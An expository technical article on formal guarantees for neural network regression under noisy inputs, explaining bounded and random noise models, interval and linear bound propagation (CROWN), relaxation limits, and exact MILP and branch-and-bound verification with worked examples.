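# Formal guarantees for neural network regression under input noise: what can be proved and what remains empirical

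## What is being guaranteed when a regression network's inputs are noisy?

Formal guarantees for neural network regression are mathematical proofs about how far a trained network's numerical predictions can move when its inputs contain errors. Regression means predicting a number, unlike classification, which picks a label from a fixed list. A regression network might estimate a car's fuel consumption from its weight and engine size, or the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image. In *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The measurements that go into such a network are never exact, because sensors drift, software rounds numbers, and occasionally someone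 deliberately tampers with the input.

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, while testing covers only the inputs tried. But a proof holds only under its stated assumptions, and "robustness" is used for several statements that are far from equivalent, so it matters which one a given proof establishes.

### The network, and a very small example

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plainest kind of neural network. It alternates two operations. An affine map multiplies the current list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of biases. Then a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, acts on each resulting number separately. With n hidden layers, the equations in Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, come to this:

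h₀ = x
hₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖhₖ + bₖ), for k = 0, …, n − 1
f(x) = Wₙhₙ + bₙ

Here x is the input, Wₖ and bₖ are weights and biases, and φ is the activation. The last step has no activation, so the output can be any real number, as regression requires. Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a deterministic function, and one can reason about it like any other.

The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight lines joined at a corner, and an MLP that uses it also computes a piecewise linear function, usually with a great many pieces.

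The smallest interesting case has one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

We call this network the ramp network. It clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. For inputs below 0, both units output zero, so the prediction is 0. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x) is active, so the prediction equals the input. Above 1, both units are active, so the prediction is x − (x − 1) = 1. At x = 0.5, the network predicts 0.5.

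### Two ways to describe the noise

A bounded perturbation is any change δ to the input x whose size is at most a stated radius r, written ‖δ‖ ≤ r. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Under the L∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single input, so a radius of 0.1 allows every input to be off by up to 0.1 at once. Under the L2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of δ. All the inputs within radius r of x form a "norm ball". This model assigns no probabilities to the perturbations, so it suits tampering, where an adversary looks for the worst one, and sensors with a firm error limit.

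A random perturbation is a draw e from a stated probability distribution, often a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Fazlyab and colleagues assume only a known mean and covariance, and list data quantization, input preprocessing and background noise as everyday sources of perturbations. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no finite radius contains every possible draw.

Some noise can be treated as either bounded or random. Rounding to one decimal place never moves an input by more than 0.05, but the rounding error can also be modeled as a random draw between −0.05 and 0.05. The choice matters more as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model adds up 100 inputs. If each can be off by as much as 0.1, the sum is off by 10 in the worst case, when all the errors are that large and have the same sign. If the errors are instead independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation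 0.1, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, and an error of 10 practically never happens.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, argue that random uncertainty often models reality better than worst-case uncertainty. That seems right for sensors but plainly not for an attacker. A random model also assumes a particular distribution, which is a stronger assumption than a maximum size. Under either model, someone has to define the noise, and no proof about the network can show that the definition matches reality. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that even randomly generated perturbations come from a domain whose metric, magnitude and structure a person defined, and that this domain only approximates the real phenomenon. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural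 networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, for example, scaled the noise on each numeric feature to that feature's own spread and left categories such as gender untouched, because changing one would alter the meaning of the data item.

### What one might prove

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes verification in general as checking whether a given output condition holds for every input that meets a given input condition. This covers bounded noise, but random noise also calls for statements about averages and probabilities. The table lists the main candidate guarantees and illustrates them with the ramp network at x = 0.5, using bounded perturbations of radius 0.1 and Gaussian perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.1.

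| Guarantee | Statement | Ramp network at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output interval | f(x + δ) lies between l and u for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Maximum deviation | f(x + δ) lies within ε of f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r | Within 0.1 |
| Mean or variance | The average of f(x + e) over the noise, or its variance, lies within stated limits | Mean exactly 0.5 |
| Probability of leaving a band | f(x + e) falls outside a stated band with probability at most q | Outside 0.3 to 0.7 about 4.6% of the time |
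| Statement with 99% confidence | A procedure based on random samples gives a true bound on that probability in at least 99% of its runs | If 459 sampled predictions all land between 0.1 and 0.9, under 1% of the noise leads outside |

An output interval and a maximum deviation give much the same information. The deviation is at most the distance from f(x) to the farther end of the interval. The interval also bounds the deviation separately above and below f(x), which matters when overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates.

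A guarantee about the mean prediction does not limit any individual prediction. If the noise in the ramp network's input had a standard deviation of 10, the mean prediction would still be exactly 0.5 by symmetry, but about 96% of the predictions would be exactly 0 or 1.

Probabilistic guarantees are weaker than worst-case ones. If a property holds for every input the noise can produce, it holds with probability one, and so meets any lower probability threshold too. Anderson and Sojoudi write this as an inequality between a deterministic and a probabilistic "robustness level". But a property that holds with high probability can still fail for some inputs. Under Gaussian noise, the ramp network can output anything from 0 to 1, so the tightest worst-case interval is that whole range, even though more than 95% of its predictions stay between 0.3 and 0.7.

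The confidence statement is the easiest to misread because it involves two probabilities. Anderson and Sojoudi took a ReLU network with five inputs, hidden layers of 35 and 30 units, and two outputs. They drew 291 random inputs and used the resulting outputs to compute a region of output space. Their theorem gives at least 99.999% confidence that this region contains at least 90% of the network's random outputs. The 90% refers to the noisy inputs the network will receive in use, while the 99.999% refers to the random draw of the 291 samples. Raising the confidence does not reduce the 10% of outputs that may fall outside the region.

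### Around one input, or everywhere

Every guarantee in the table is local, meaning that it concerns a single input x. A global guarantee covers a whole domain of inputs X. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) defines this to mean that whenever two inputs in X differ by at most r in the L∞ norm, their outputs differ by at most ε.

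Wang and colleagues give a toy network on which local and global guarantees can be compared by hand. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)). Perturbing each input by up to 0.1 around the origin raises the output from 0 to at most 0.125. Over the whole domain, the same perturbations can change the output by as much as 0.2. This happens where all three units are active, because the output there equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and moving the inputs 0.1 in opposite directions changes it by 0.15 + 0.05.

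Local properties are the more common target because they are easier to specify, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods. However, a guarantee around one test sample does not extend to the next, which is a serious limitation for a controller on a moving vehicle. Wang and colleagues note that future inputs are unknown, and that running a local proof on each new input is too slow for most practical systems. Certifying every point in a dataset and taking the worst result still leaves most of the domain uncovered.

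### Regression needs a tolerance

In classification, the natural property to prove is that the label does not change. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) defines robustness for both classification and regression. A classifier is robust at an input if every input within a given radius gets the same label. A regression model is robust if every input within the radius gets an output within some tolerance of the original output, and that tolerance has to be chosen. Requiring no change at all would be too strict, because the ramp network at 0.5 would fail at every radius above zero even though its behaviour is not erratic.

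The user picks a tolerance ε. One option is to base it on the model's own accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this in a related problem, where it limits how far a small "circuit" extracted from the regression network TaxiNet may differ from the full network it is meant to reproduce. It sets the tolerance to 0.92, the full network's root mean squared error, on the grounds that a looser value would let the circuit differ from the network by more than the network differs from the truth. The other option is to base ε on how much error the system using the prediction can tolerate. For example, if a braking system can tolerate a distance error of half a metre, ε is half a metre. This option seems better when that limit is known, because a model's typical error has no particular connection to what is safe.

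One can also fix the tolerance and find the largest radius that satisfies it. For the ramp network at 0.5 with ε = 0.2, that radius is 0.2. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, pose the problem this way and centre the tolerance band on the model's clean prediction, which is available when the model is in use, whereas the true value usually isn't.

### A stable prediction can still be wrong

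Centring the band on the prediction has a cost. Let y be the true value for the clean input x, and suppose the noise affects only the measurement, so that y stays put. The triangle inequality then gives

|f(x + δ) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(x + δ) − f(x)|

The error under noise is at most the clean error plus the deviation, and a robustness proof bounds only the deviation. If the true value at x = 0.5 were 0.9, the guarantee that the ramp network's output moves by no more than 0.1 would still hold, but every prediction within that bound would be wrong by at least 0.3. Similarly, a network that always outputs 7 has zero deviation everywhere, regardless of its clean error.

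Wang and colleagues applied the inequality to a simulated cruise control system in which a convolutional network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. They proved that changing every pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The largest error on clean images in their dataset was 0.0730. Together these come to 0.1298, which is within the 0.14 distance error that a separate analysis of the controller had shown to be safe. In over 1,000 minutes of simulation with adversarial images at that noise level, the error never left the permitted range. At 10/255, well above the noise level the proof assumes, about 17% of the simulations reached unsafe states.

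However, only one of the two numbers in the sum, 0.0568, is proved. The other, 0.0730, is the largest error measured on the images the researchers had collected. An unseen image could produce a larger error, so the safety conclusion is not fully proved.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved a bound on the error itself. Because nothing defines the correct output away from the labelled data points, they assumed an idealised road scene and an exact mathematical model of the camera. A convolutional network had to recover the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from the image. They divided the range of camera positions into 960,000 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of true values, a box containing all the images the camera could produce, and the range of network outputs over that box. Comparing true values with outputs gave an error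 bound of 12.66 length units for the offset, on a scale 80 units wide, and 7.13° for the angle. The largest errors they found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08°. Most regression data has no such model of the measurement process, and without one, clean accuracy can only be estimated on test sets.

The same distinction applies to average errors. Levene and Harris distinguish the mean squared difference between noisy predictions and true values from the mean squared difference between noisy and clean predictions. The triangle inequality relates the square roots of these quantities, as above, but it gives only an upper limit. Noise can move a wrong prediction towards the truth as well as away from it, so Levene and Harris expect the error under small noise to fluctuate around the clean error.

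### Proofs, near-proofs and tests

A certificate is a computed bound together with a proof that the bound holds for the network under stated assumptions. A method that produces certificates is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. Suppose a sound but incomplete method bounds the ramp network's output between 0.3 and 0.7 when the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. The bound is correct, but it is too loose to show a user whose tolerance is 0.15 that the network meets it. This is why ISO/IEC allows for three results from a formal analysis: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive answer.

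Papers use the word "sound" inconsistently for verification procedures that rely on sampling. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to a procedure whose answers are correct with at least a chosen probability. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call such procedures "probably sound" and reserve "sound" for bounds that hold with certainty, including bounds on a probability. The second usage is safer because it lets readers easily distinguish a statistical guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence, from a proof.

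Empirical robustness is the largest deviation that testing or a deliberate attack has found. It is a lower bound on the true worst case, because a harder search might find something larger, while a sound certificate gives an upper bound. For a fuel-consumption MLP with 64 hidden units and inputs perturbed by up to 0.001, Wang and colleagues searched around every point in the dataset with projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a damaging perturbation while staying within the allowed radius. The largest deviation they found was 0.0452, and their certificate for the whole input domain was 0.0731, so the true maximum lies between the two. Exact methods had produced no answer after 24 hours. They did finish on a network with 16 hidden units, where the true maximum was 0.0496 and the certified bound was 0.0653.

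## How can a prediction be bounded for every perturbation up to a given size?

Bound propagation is the standard way to bound a prediction over a whole norm ball. It starts with the range of possible inputs and works layer by layer, computing for each unit a range guaranteed to contain every value that unit can take. It is fast because it doesn't search for the worst perturbation, but the final range is usually wider than the true one.

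### Interval arithmetic

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper number per unit. Suppose the values h entering an affine layer lie between l and u. A positive weight contributes least when its input is at the lower end of its range, and a negative weight contributes least when its input is at the upper end. So we split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which does the same for the negative entries. Then Wh + b lies between

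l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so after the activation each unit lies between ReLU(l′) and ReLU(u′). The same holds for any other increasing activation, such as tanh, with that function in place of ReLU. Repeating the two steps up to the last affine layer gives an output interval.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the affine step in terms of the interval's centre μ and radius r. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This gives the same bounds with two matrix multiplications instead of four, so the whole analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

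If the ramp network's input is x = 0.5 with noise of size up to 1, x lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The first unit's input is x, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The second unit's input is x − 1, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The last layer subtracts the second output from the first, which gives computed bounds of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The true range is 0 to 1, so the computed interval is twice as wide as necessary.

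The extra width comes from combinations of unit values that no single input can produce. An output of 1.5 would need x = 1.5 for the first unit and x ≤ 1 for the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it computes a separate range for each unit and doesn't record that both depend on the same x. The gap is larger at x = 3 with the same noise. Both units are active for every allowed input, so the prediction is always exactly 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 3.

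How loose the bounds are depends on both the function and how the network computes it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a different construction for step-like functions, which writes the ramp as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). The inner ReLU raises values below 0 to 0, and the outer one then lowers values above 1 to 1, so the interval bounds are exactly 0 to 1. The paper also proves that every monotone piecewise linear function of one input has a network that computes it with exact interval bounds.

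For functions that change direction, there may be no network whose interval bounds are tight on every range of inputs. A theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) implies that any ReLU network computing |x| has loose interval bounds on some range. There is also no particular reason to expect a trained network to have tight bounds unless its training took them into account.

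### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear relaxation bounds each unit's value above and below by linear functions of the network's input rather than by two constants, so the bounds retain how units depend on the same input. Affine layers need no approximation because they map linear functions to linear functions. A ReLU whose input range lies entirely above or below zero needs none either, because it is linear on that range. Only an "unstable" ReLU, whose input may take either sign, must be approximated.

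Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, set out the best-known version, called CROWN. If an unstable unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and is the lowest straight line that stays above it. The lower line passes through the corner at zero and has an adjustable slope α. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly in 2019, and Baader and colleagues describe it as mathematically identical to CROWN. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) groups both with related methods under the name LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis) and automates the derivation for general network architectures. The approach also covers smooth activations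 such as tanh and sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the two lines. Handling these activations added only about 20% to the computation in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

In the ramp network with noise of size up to 1, both units are unstable. The formula gives these upper lines:

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.375
ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.25x + 0.125

To bound the prediction from above, we replace the first unit with its upper line. The second unit enters with a minus sign, so we replace it with its lower line, α₂(x − 1):

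f(x) ≤ 0.75x + 0.375 − α₂(x − 1)

With α₂ = 0.75 the terms in x cancel, leaving f(x) ≤ 1.125. For the lower bound the roles swap:

f(x) ≥ α₁x − (0.25x + 0.125)

With α₁ = 0.25, this gives f(x) ≥ −0.125. The proved range is therefore −0.125 to 1.125, which extends past the true range by 0.125 at each end, compared with 0.5 for intervals.

### Working back to the input

In a deeper network, the substitution starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time. At each layer, the current bound is a linear expression in that layer's units. For an upper bound, each unit with a positive coefficient is replaced by its upper line, and each unit with a negative coefficient by its lower line. Substituting the affine map that feeds these units then gives a linear expression in the previous layer's units, and the signs of its coefficients determine the next choice of lines.

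The process ends with an inequality f(x) ≤ a·x + c, where a contains one coefficient for each input. The largest value of the right-hand side over a ball of radius r around x₀ is a·x₀ + c + r‖a‖*, which can be computed without an optimization solver. Here ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for L∞ noise and their Euclidean length for L2 noise.

Wang and colleagues' toy network, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)), has two layers of ReLUs and is still small enough to bound by hand. Each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so each inner unit's input lies between −0.15 and 0.15, and its upper line has slope 0.5. The input to the outer ReLU is then at most

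0.5(x₁ + 0.5x₂) + 0.075 − α(−0.5x₁ + x₂)

With α = 0.25, the terms in x₂ cancel and the expression becomes 0.625x₁ + 0.075, which is at most 0.1375. The outer ReLU leaves a positive upper bound unchanged, so the output is also at most 0.1375. The true maximum is 0.125, and intervals give an upper bound of 0.15.

The lines for each unstable unit depend on l and u, so those limits have to be computed first. One way is to treat each hidden unit as the output and run the same backward substitution from there, beginning with the first layer. A loose range in an early layer gives looser lines, which loosen the ranges in every later layer.

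### Choosing the lower slopes

CROWN's default rule sets α to 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. An older method called Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. On large MLP classifiers, Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19% to 26% larger with CROWN's rule than with Fast-Lin's. On the ramp network, however, CROWN's rule gives bounds of −0.5 to 1.5, no better than interval bounds, while Fast-Lin's gives −0.375 to 1.375. Minimizing the area at each unit doesn't always give the tightest final bound, because the best slope for one unit depends on the other units.

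*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as variables and tunes them by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. The optimizer adjusts the slopes to make the lower bound on the prediction as high as possible and, separately, to make the upper bound as low as possible. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bounds hold even if the optimizer stops early or settles on a poor solution. The optimization can also tighten the ranges of the hidden units, which improves the lines.

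The table compares output ranges for the ramp network at x = 0.5.

| Method | Noise up to 0.5 | Noise up to 1 | Noise up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| Linear bounds, CROWN's default slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| Linear bounds, parallel lines | 0 to 1 | −0.375 to 1.375 | −0.9375 to 1.9375 |
| Linear bounds, optimized slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.125 to 1.125 | −0.5625 to 1.5625 |
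| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Up to a radius of 0.5, both units are stable and every method is exact. Beyond that, all the bounds widen as the radius grows, but the true range does not.

Every range in the table is still a valid bound, because each contains the true range. With noise of size up to 1, the prediction moves by at most 0.5. Optimized linear bounds guarantee a limit of 0.625, and intervals guarantee a limit of 1. If a user can tolerate a change of 0.7, the linear bounds prove that the prediction stays within tolerance, but the intervals do not. At a tolerance of 0.55, both methods are inconclusive.

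To find the largest radius they can certify for a fixed tolerance, Zhang and colleagues use binary search, raising the radius when the proof succeeds and lowering it when it fails. With a tolerance of 0.6, the ramp network at x = 0.5 is safe at every radius, but intervals certify a radius of only 0.6 and optimized linear bounds certify about 0.93. A certified radius is therefore a lower limit on the network's robustness, and a small one may reflect a weak method rather than a fragile network.

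### The dual route

Lagrangian duality, a standard technique in optimization, leads to the same kind of bound. In the ramp network, give each unit its own copy of the input, p for the first and q for the second, and add the term λ(q − p) to the output. In the real network the copies are equal and the term is zero. If we let p and q vary separately between −0.5 and 1.5, the maximum can only rise, so for any λ the prediction is at most

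max over p of [ReLU(p) − λp] + max over q of [λq − ReLU(q − 1)]

Each part now involves one number and is easy to maximize. With λ = 0, there is no penalty for disagreement between the copies, and the bound is 1.5, the interval result. With λ = 0.75, the maxima of the two parts are 0.375 and 0.75, which sum to 1.125, the result from the linear bounds. The two bounds agree whenever λ equals the lower slope α₂, for every value between 0 and 1.

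Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this agreement is general. Wong and Kolter had taken the dual of a relaxed problem that replaced ReLUs with lines, while Dvijotham and colleagues had taken the dual of the original problem. Under mild conditions, the best bound from either dual equals the best bound from relaxing each activation separately. The dual view is still useful because any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues used a second neural network to choose the multipliers, as Gowal and colleagues mention, and errors by that network could loosen the bound but not make it false.

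### Cost

For m layers of n units each, an ordinary prediction takes about mn² multiplications, and interval propagation takes roughly twice that. For CROWN, the number of multiplications grows as m²n³ because every hidden unit needs its own backward substitution, and substitutions from later layers pass through more layers. Doubling the depth multiplies this number by about four, and doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

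In Zhang and colleagues' tests with L∞ noise on a single processor core, CROWN averaged 3.6 seconds per image for an MLP with 4 layers of 1,024 units and 49 seconds for one with 6 layers of 2,048 units. Many regression MLPs are far smaller than either. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says bound propagation can scale to millions of neurons.

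The strongest verification tools are still based on linear bounds. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting into cases, won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The limits of relaxing one unit at a time

Even with optimized slopes, the bounds can be loose. The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU's graph is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and z. A linear program can use both lower lines at once, whereas CROWN can use only one. Even the linear program gives a range of −0.125 to 1.125 for the ramp network. At x = 1, the triangle allows the first unit to output 1.125 instead of 1, and no lower line for the second unit can offset the extra 0.125.

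Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. To measure its effect, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years. One classifier was an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on attacked images of handwritten digits. With each pixel perturbed by up to 0.03, an exact solver with a time limit showed that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify between 4.18% and 5.78% of test images. The triangle relaxation could prove only that this share was at most 10.04%, and a faster dual method gave an upper bound of 13.40%. Most of the gap between the 4.18% lower bound and the triangle relaxation's upper bound therefore came from the relaxation, not from weak attacks. At a perturbation of 0.1, the exact solver's upper bound was 34.37% and the triangle relaxation's was 61.59%.

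These classification results bear on regression because the method certifies a label by bounding the difference between two output scores, and the same calculation can bound a regression output. The percentages do not carry over, since they depend on how many images fall near the threshold.

Salman and colleagues trace the looseness to three causes. The relaxation treats the inputs to a layer's ReLUs as if they could vary independently within their ranges, errors in early ranges carry over to later layers, and each unstable unit adds some error. Splitting an unstable unit into its active and inactive cases removes that unit's error but leaves two problems to solve instead of one.

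The triangle relaxation can be loose even for a function as simple as max(x, y), which equals y + ReLU(x − y). With both inputs between 0 and 1, it gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. The exact maximum is still easy to find by hand, because raising either input never lowers the function, so it is largest where both inputs are largest.

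Relaxing several units together can give tighter bounds. As x runs from −0.5 to 1.5, the two hidden units of the ramp network trace a path with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). The first unit's output minus the second's is 0, 1 and 1 at these corners. This difference therefore stays between 0 and 1 for any convex combination of the corners, so a joint relaxation gives the exact range. Because joint relaxation takes longer to compute, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) applies it only to a small subset of neurons, chosen by heuristics that identify where single-unit bounds are weakest. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) offers another way past the barrier, using a tighter relaxation that still handles one unit at a time.

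Even joint relaxations are not exact for ReLU networks in general, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. They become exact if one adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU units to the network or divides the input region into suitable convex pieces.

### Noise measured by its Euclidean length

Bound propagation fits L∞ noise best, because an L∞ ball is a box and the method describes each layer's values with boxes. L2 noise suits cases where the total error across the inputs is limited, so that they cannot all be badly wrong at once. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius r in n dimensions has corners at distance r√n from the centre. With 100 inputs, linear bounds that hold over the whole box must therefore allow for perturbations up to ten times as long as any that can occur.

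In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons. α-CROWN verified only 2.5% of the test images under L2 noise. Multiplying together a sensitivity limit for each layer, a much cruder method, verified 47.5%. Their method verified 63.5%. It adds one parameter per layer and adjusts the linear bounds so that they need to hold only over the L2 ball.

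SDP-CROWN works best on networks trained to have low sensitivity. It encloses each layer's possible values in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes. On other networks, the true set of values is often tilted and narrow, so the ellipsoid fits poorly. The affine-image method of 2026 keeps the tilted shape. Chiu and colleagues report that, on five networks not trained for low sensitivity, it improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the previous best methods.

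## Can the exact worst-case prediction be computed?

The exact worst-case prediction of a ReLU network can be computed, given enough time. Linear relaxation is loose because it lets an unstable unit output values that lie between the two straight pieces of its graph. Exact methods restrict every unit to one piece or the other. Once we fix a piece for every unit, the network is an affine function, and finding its largest output is an ordinary linear program. But *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that the number of combinations can reach 2ᴺ for N ReLUs. That limit is 4 for the ramp network and about 10⁴⁵ for a network with 150 units.

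### Encoding the network with binary variables

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such problems already exist, so the main task is to write the network in this form. Affine layers are linear equations already. For each unstable ReLU, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add one binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four linear constraints. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and its output is y, the constraints are

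y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 turns the third line into y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and the second line then requires z ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 turns the last line into y ≤ z, so y must equal z, and the first line then requires z ≥ 0. Together, the two cases give exactly the ReLU's graph. The bound is exact only because a must be a whole number. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the same four lines would describe the triangle relaxation, which gives the loose bound.

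For the ramp network at x = 0.5 with noise of size up to 1, the input lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and both units are unstable. The two binary variables give four cases:

| a₁ (first unit) | a₂ (second unit) | Inputs that fit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | x |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | None, since x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1 | None |

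The largest prediction is therefore exactly 1 and the smallest exactly 0. Interval arithmetic gave loose bounds because it allowed the first unit to be high while the second was zero. The solver allows that combination only where some real input produces it. It also returns an input that attains the worst case, which is useful for debugging the model.

Any valid bounds l and u give the same exact answer, but tight bounds make the solver much faster, and a unit whose range doesn't cross zero needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute ranges with interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programs only for units whose range still crosses zero.

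The encoding is exact only for piecewise linear activations, which excludes tanh and sigmoid. The set of allowed inputs must also have flat sides, as an L∞ ball does. An L2 ball is curved, so it requires a quadratic constraint.

### What a run proves if it stops early

To avoid trying every case one by one, a solver starts by letting the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the maximum. For the ramp network this bound is 1.125, at x = 1. The network's actual prediction at x = 1 is 1, so the true maximum is at least 1. After a single linear program, the maximum must therefore lie between 1 and 1.125. The solver then raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound until they meet.

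If the run stops before then, the upper figure is still a certificate. The first step was already enough for a user who can tolerate predictions up to 1.2, but the solver would have to continue for a limit of 1.05. If the solver is only asked whether a limit holds, a run that stops too soon gives no answer, and Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete method with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Even so, running a complete method for longer can settle more questions, whereas a fixed relaxation gives the same answer regardless of the time allowed.

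Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied the encoding to plain regression MLPs with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The networks predict how much power each generator on a grid should produce, given the demand at each location. Demand at each location could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, so the results cover a whole operating range rather than the neighbourhood of one input. The researchers calculated how badly the predictions could violate generator and power line limits. For grids with up to 300 nodes, tightening the units' ranges on a laptop took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving the programs exactly took another 1.4 minutes.

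They also bounded the distance between the prediction and the correct answer, which robustness proofs normally don't do. They could do this because the correct answer is the solution of a linear program, so its optimality conditions could be added to the same MILP as the network. The combined problem is harder to solve. The four smallest grids took 0.3 minutes on average and a grid with 118 nodes took 25.6 minutes, while the two largest had no exact answer after 3 hours.

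To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues used a shortcut that weakens these guarantees. They treated a unit as always on or always off if it had behaved that way on all their training and test samples. More than half the units met this condition. But a unit that stays off on 100,000 samples could still switch on somewhere else in the domain. The reported maxima are exact only if none of these units switches anywhere in the domain, which could have been proved for a unit by showing that the range of its input doesn't cross zero.

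### Branch and bound

Inside the MILP solver is a general strategy called branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) showed that many exact verifiers, which had grown out of separate research communities, could be described as versions of it. The strategy combines a fast bounding method with a rule for dividing a problem in two:

1. Bound the prediction over the whole set of allowed inputs.
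2. If the bound meets the user's limit, stop, because the property holds. If a test input breaks the limit, stop, because the property is false.
3. Otherwise split the problem into two cases and repeat for each.

The proof is complete when every remaining case has a good enough bound. If time runs out first, the worst bound across all cases, open and closed, is still valid for the whole set.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each subproblem by a region of inputs and a list of ReLUs whose inputs have a fixed sign. A subproblem can therefore be split in two ways. An input split divides the region in two, usually by halving the range of one input. A ReLU split creates one subproblem where a ReLU's input is negative and another where it is positive.

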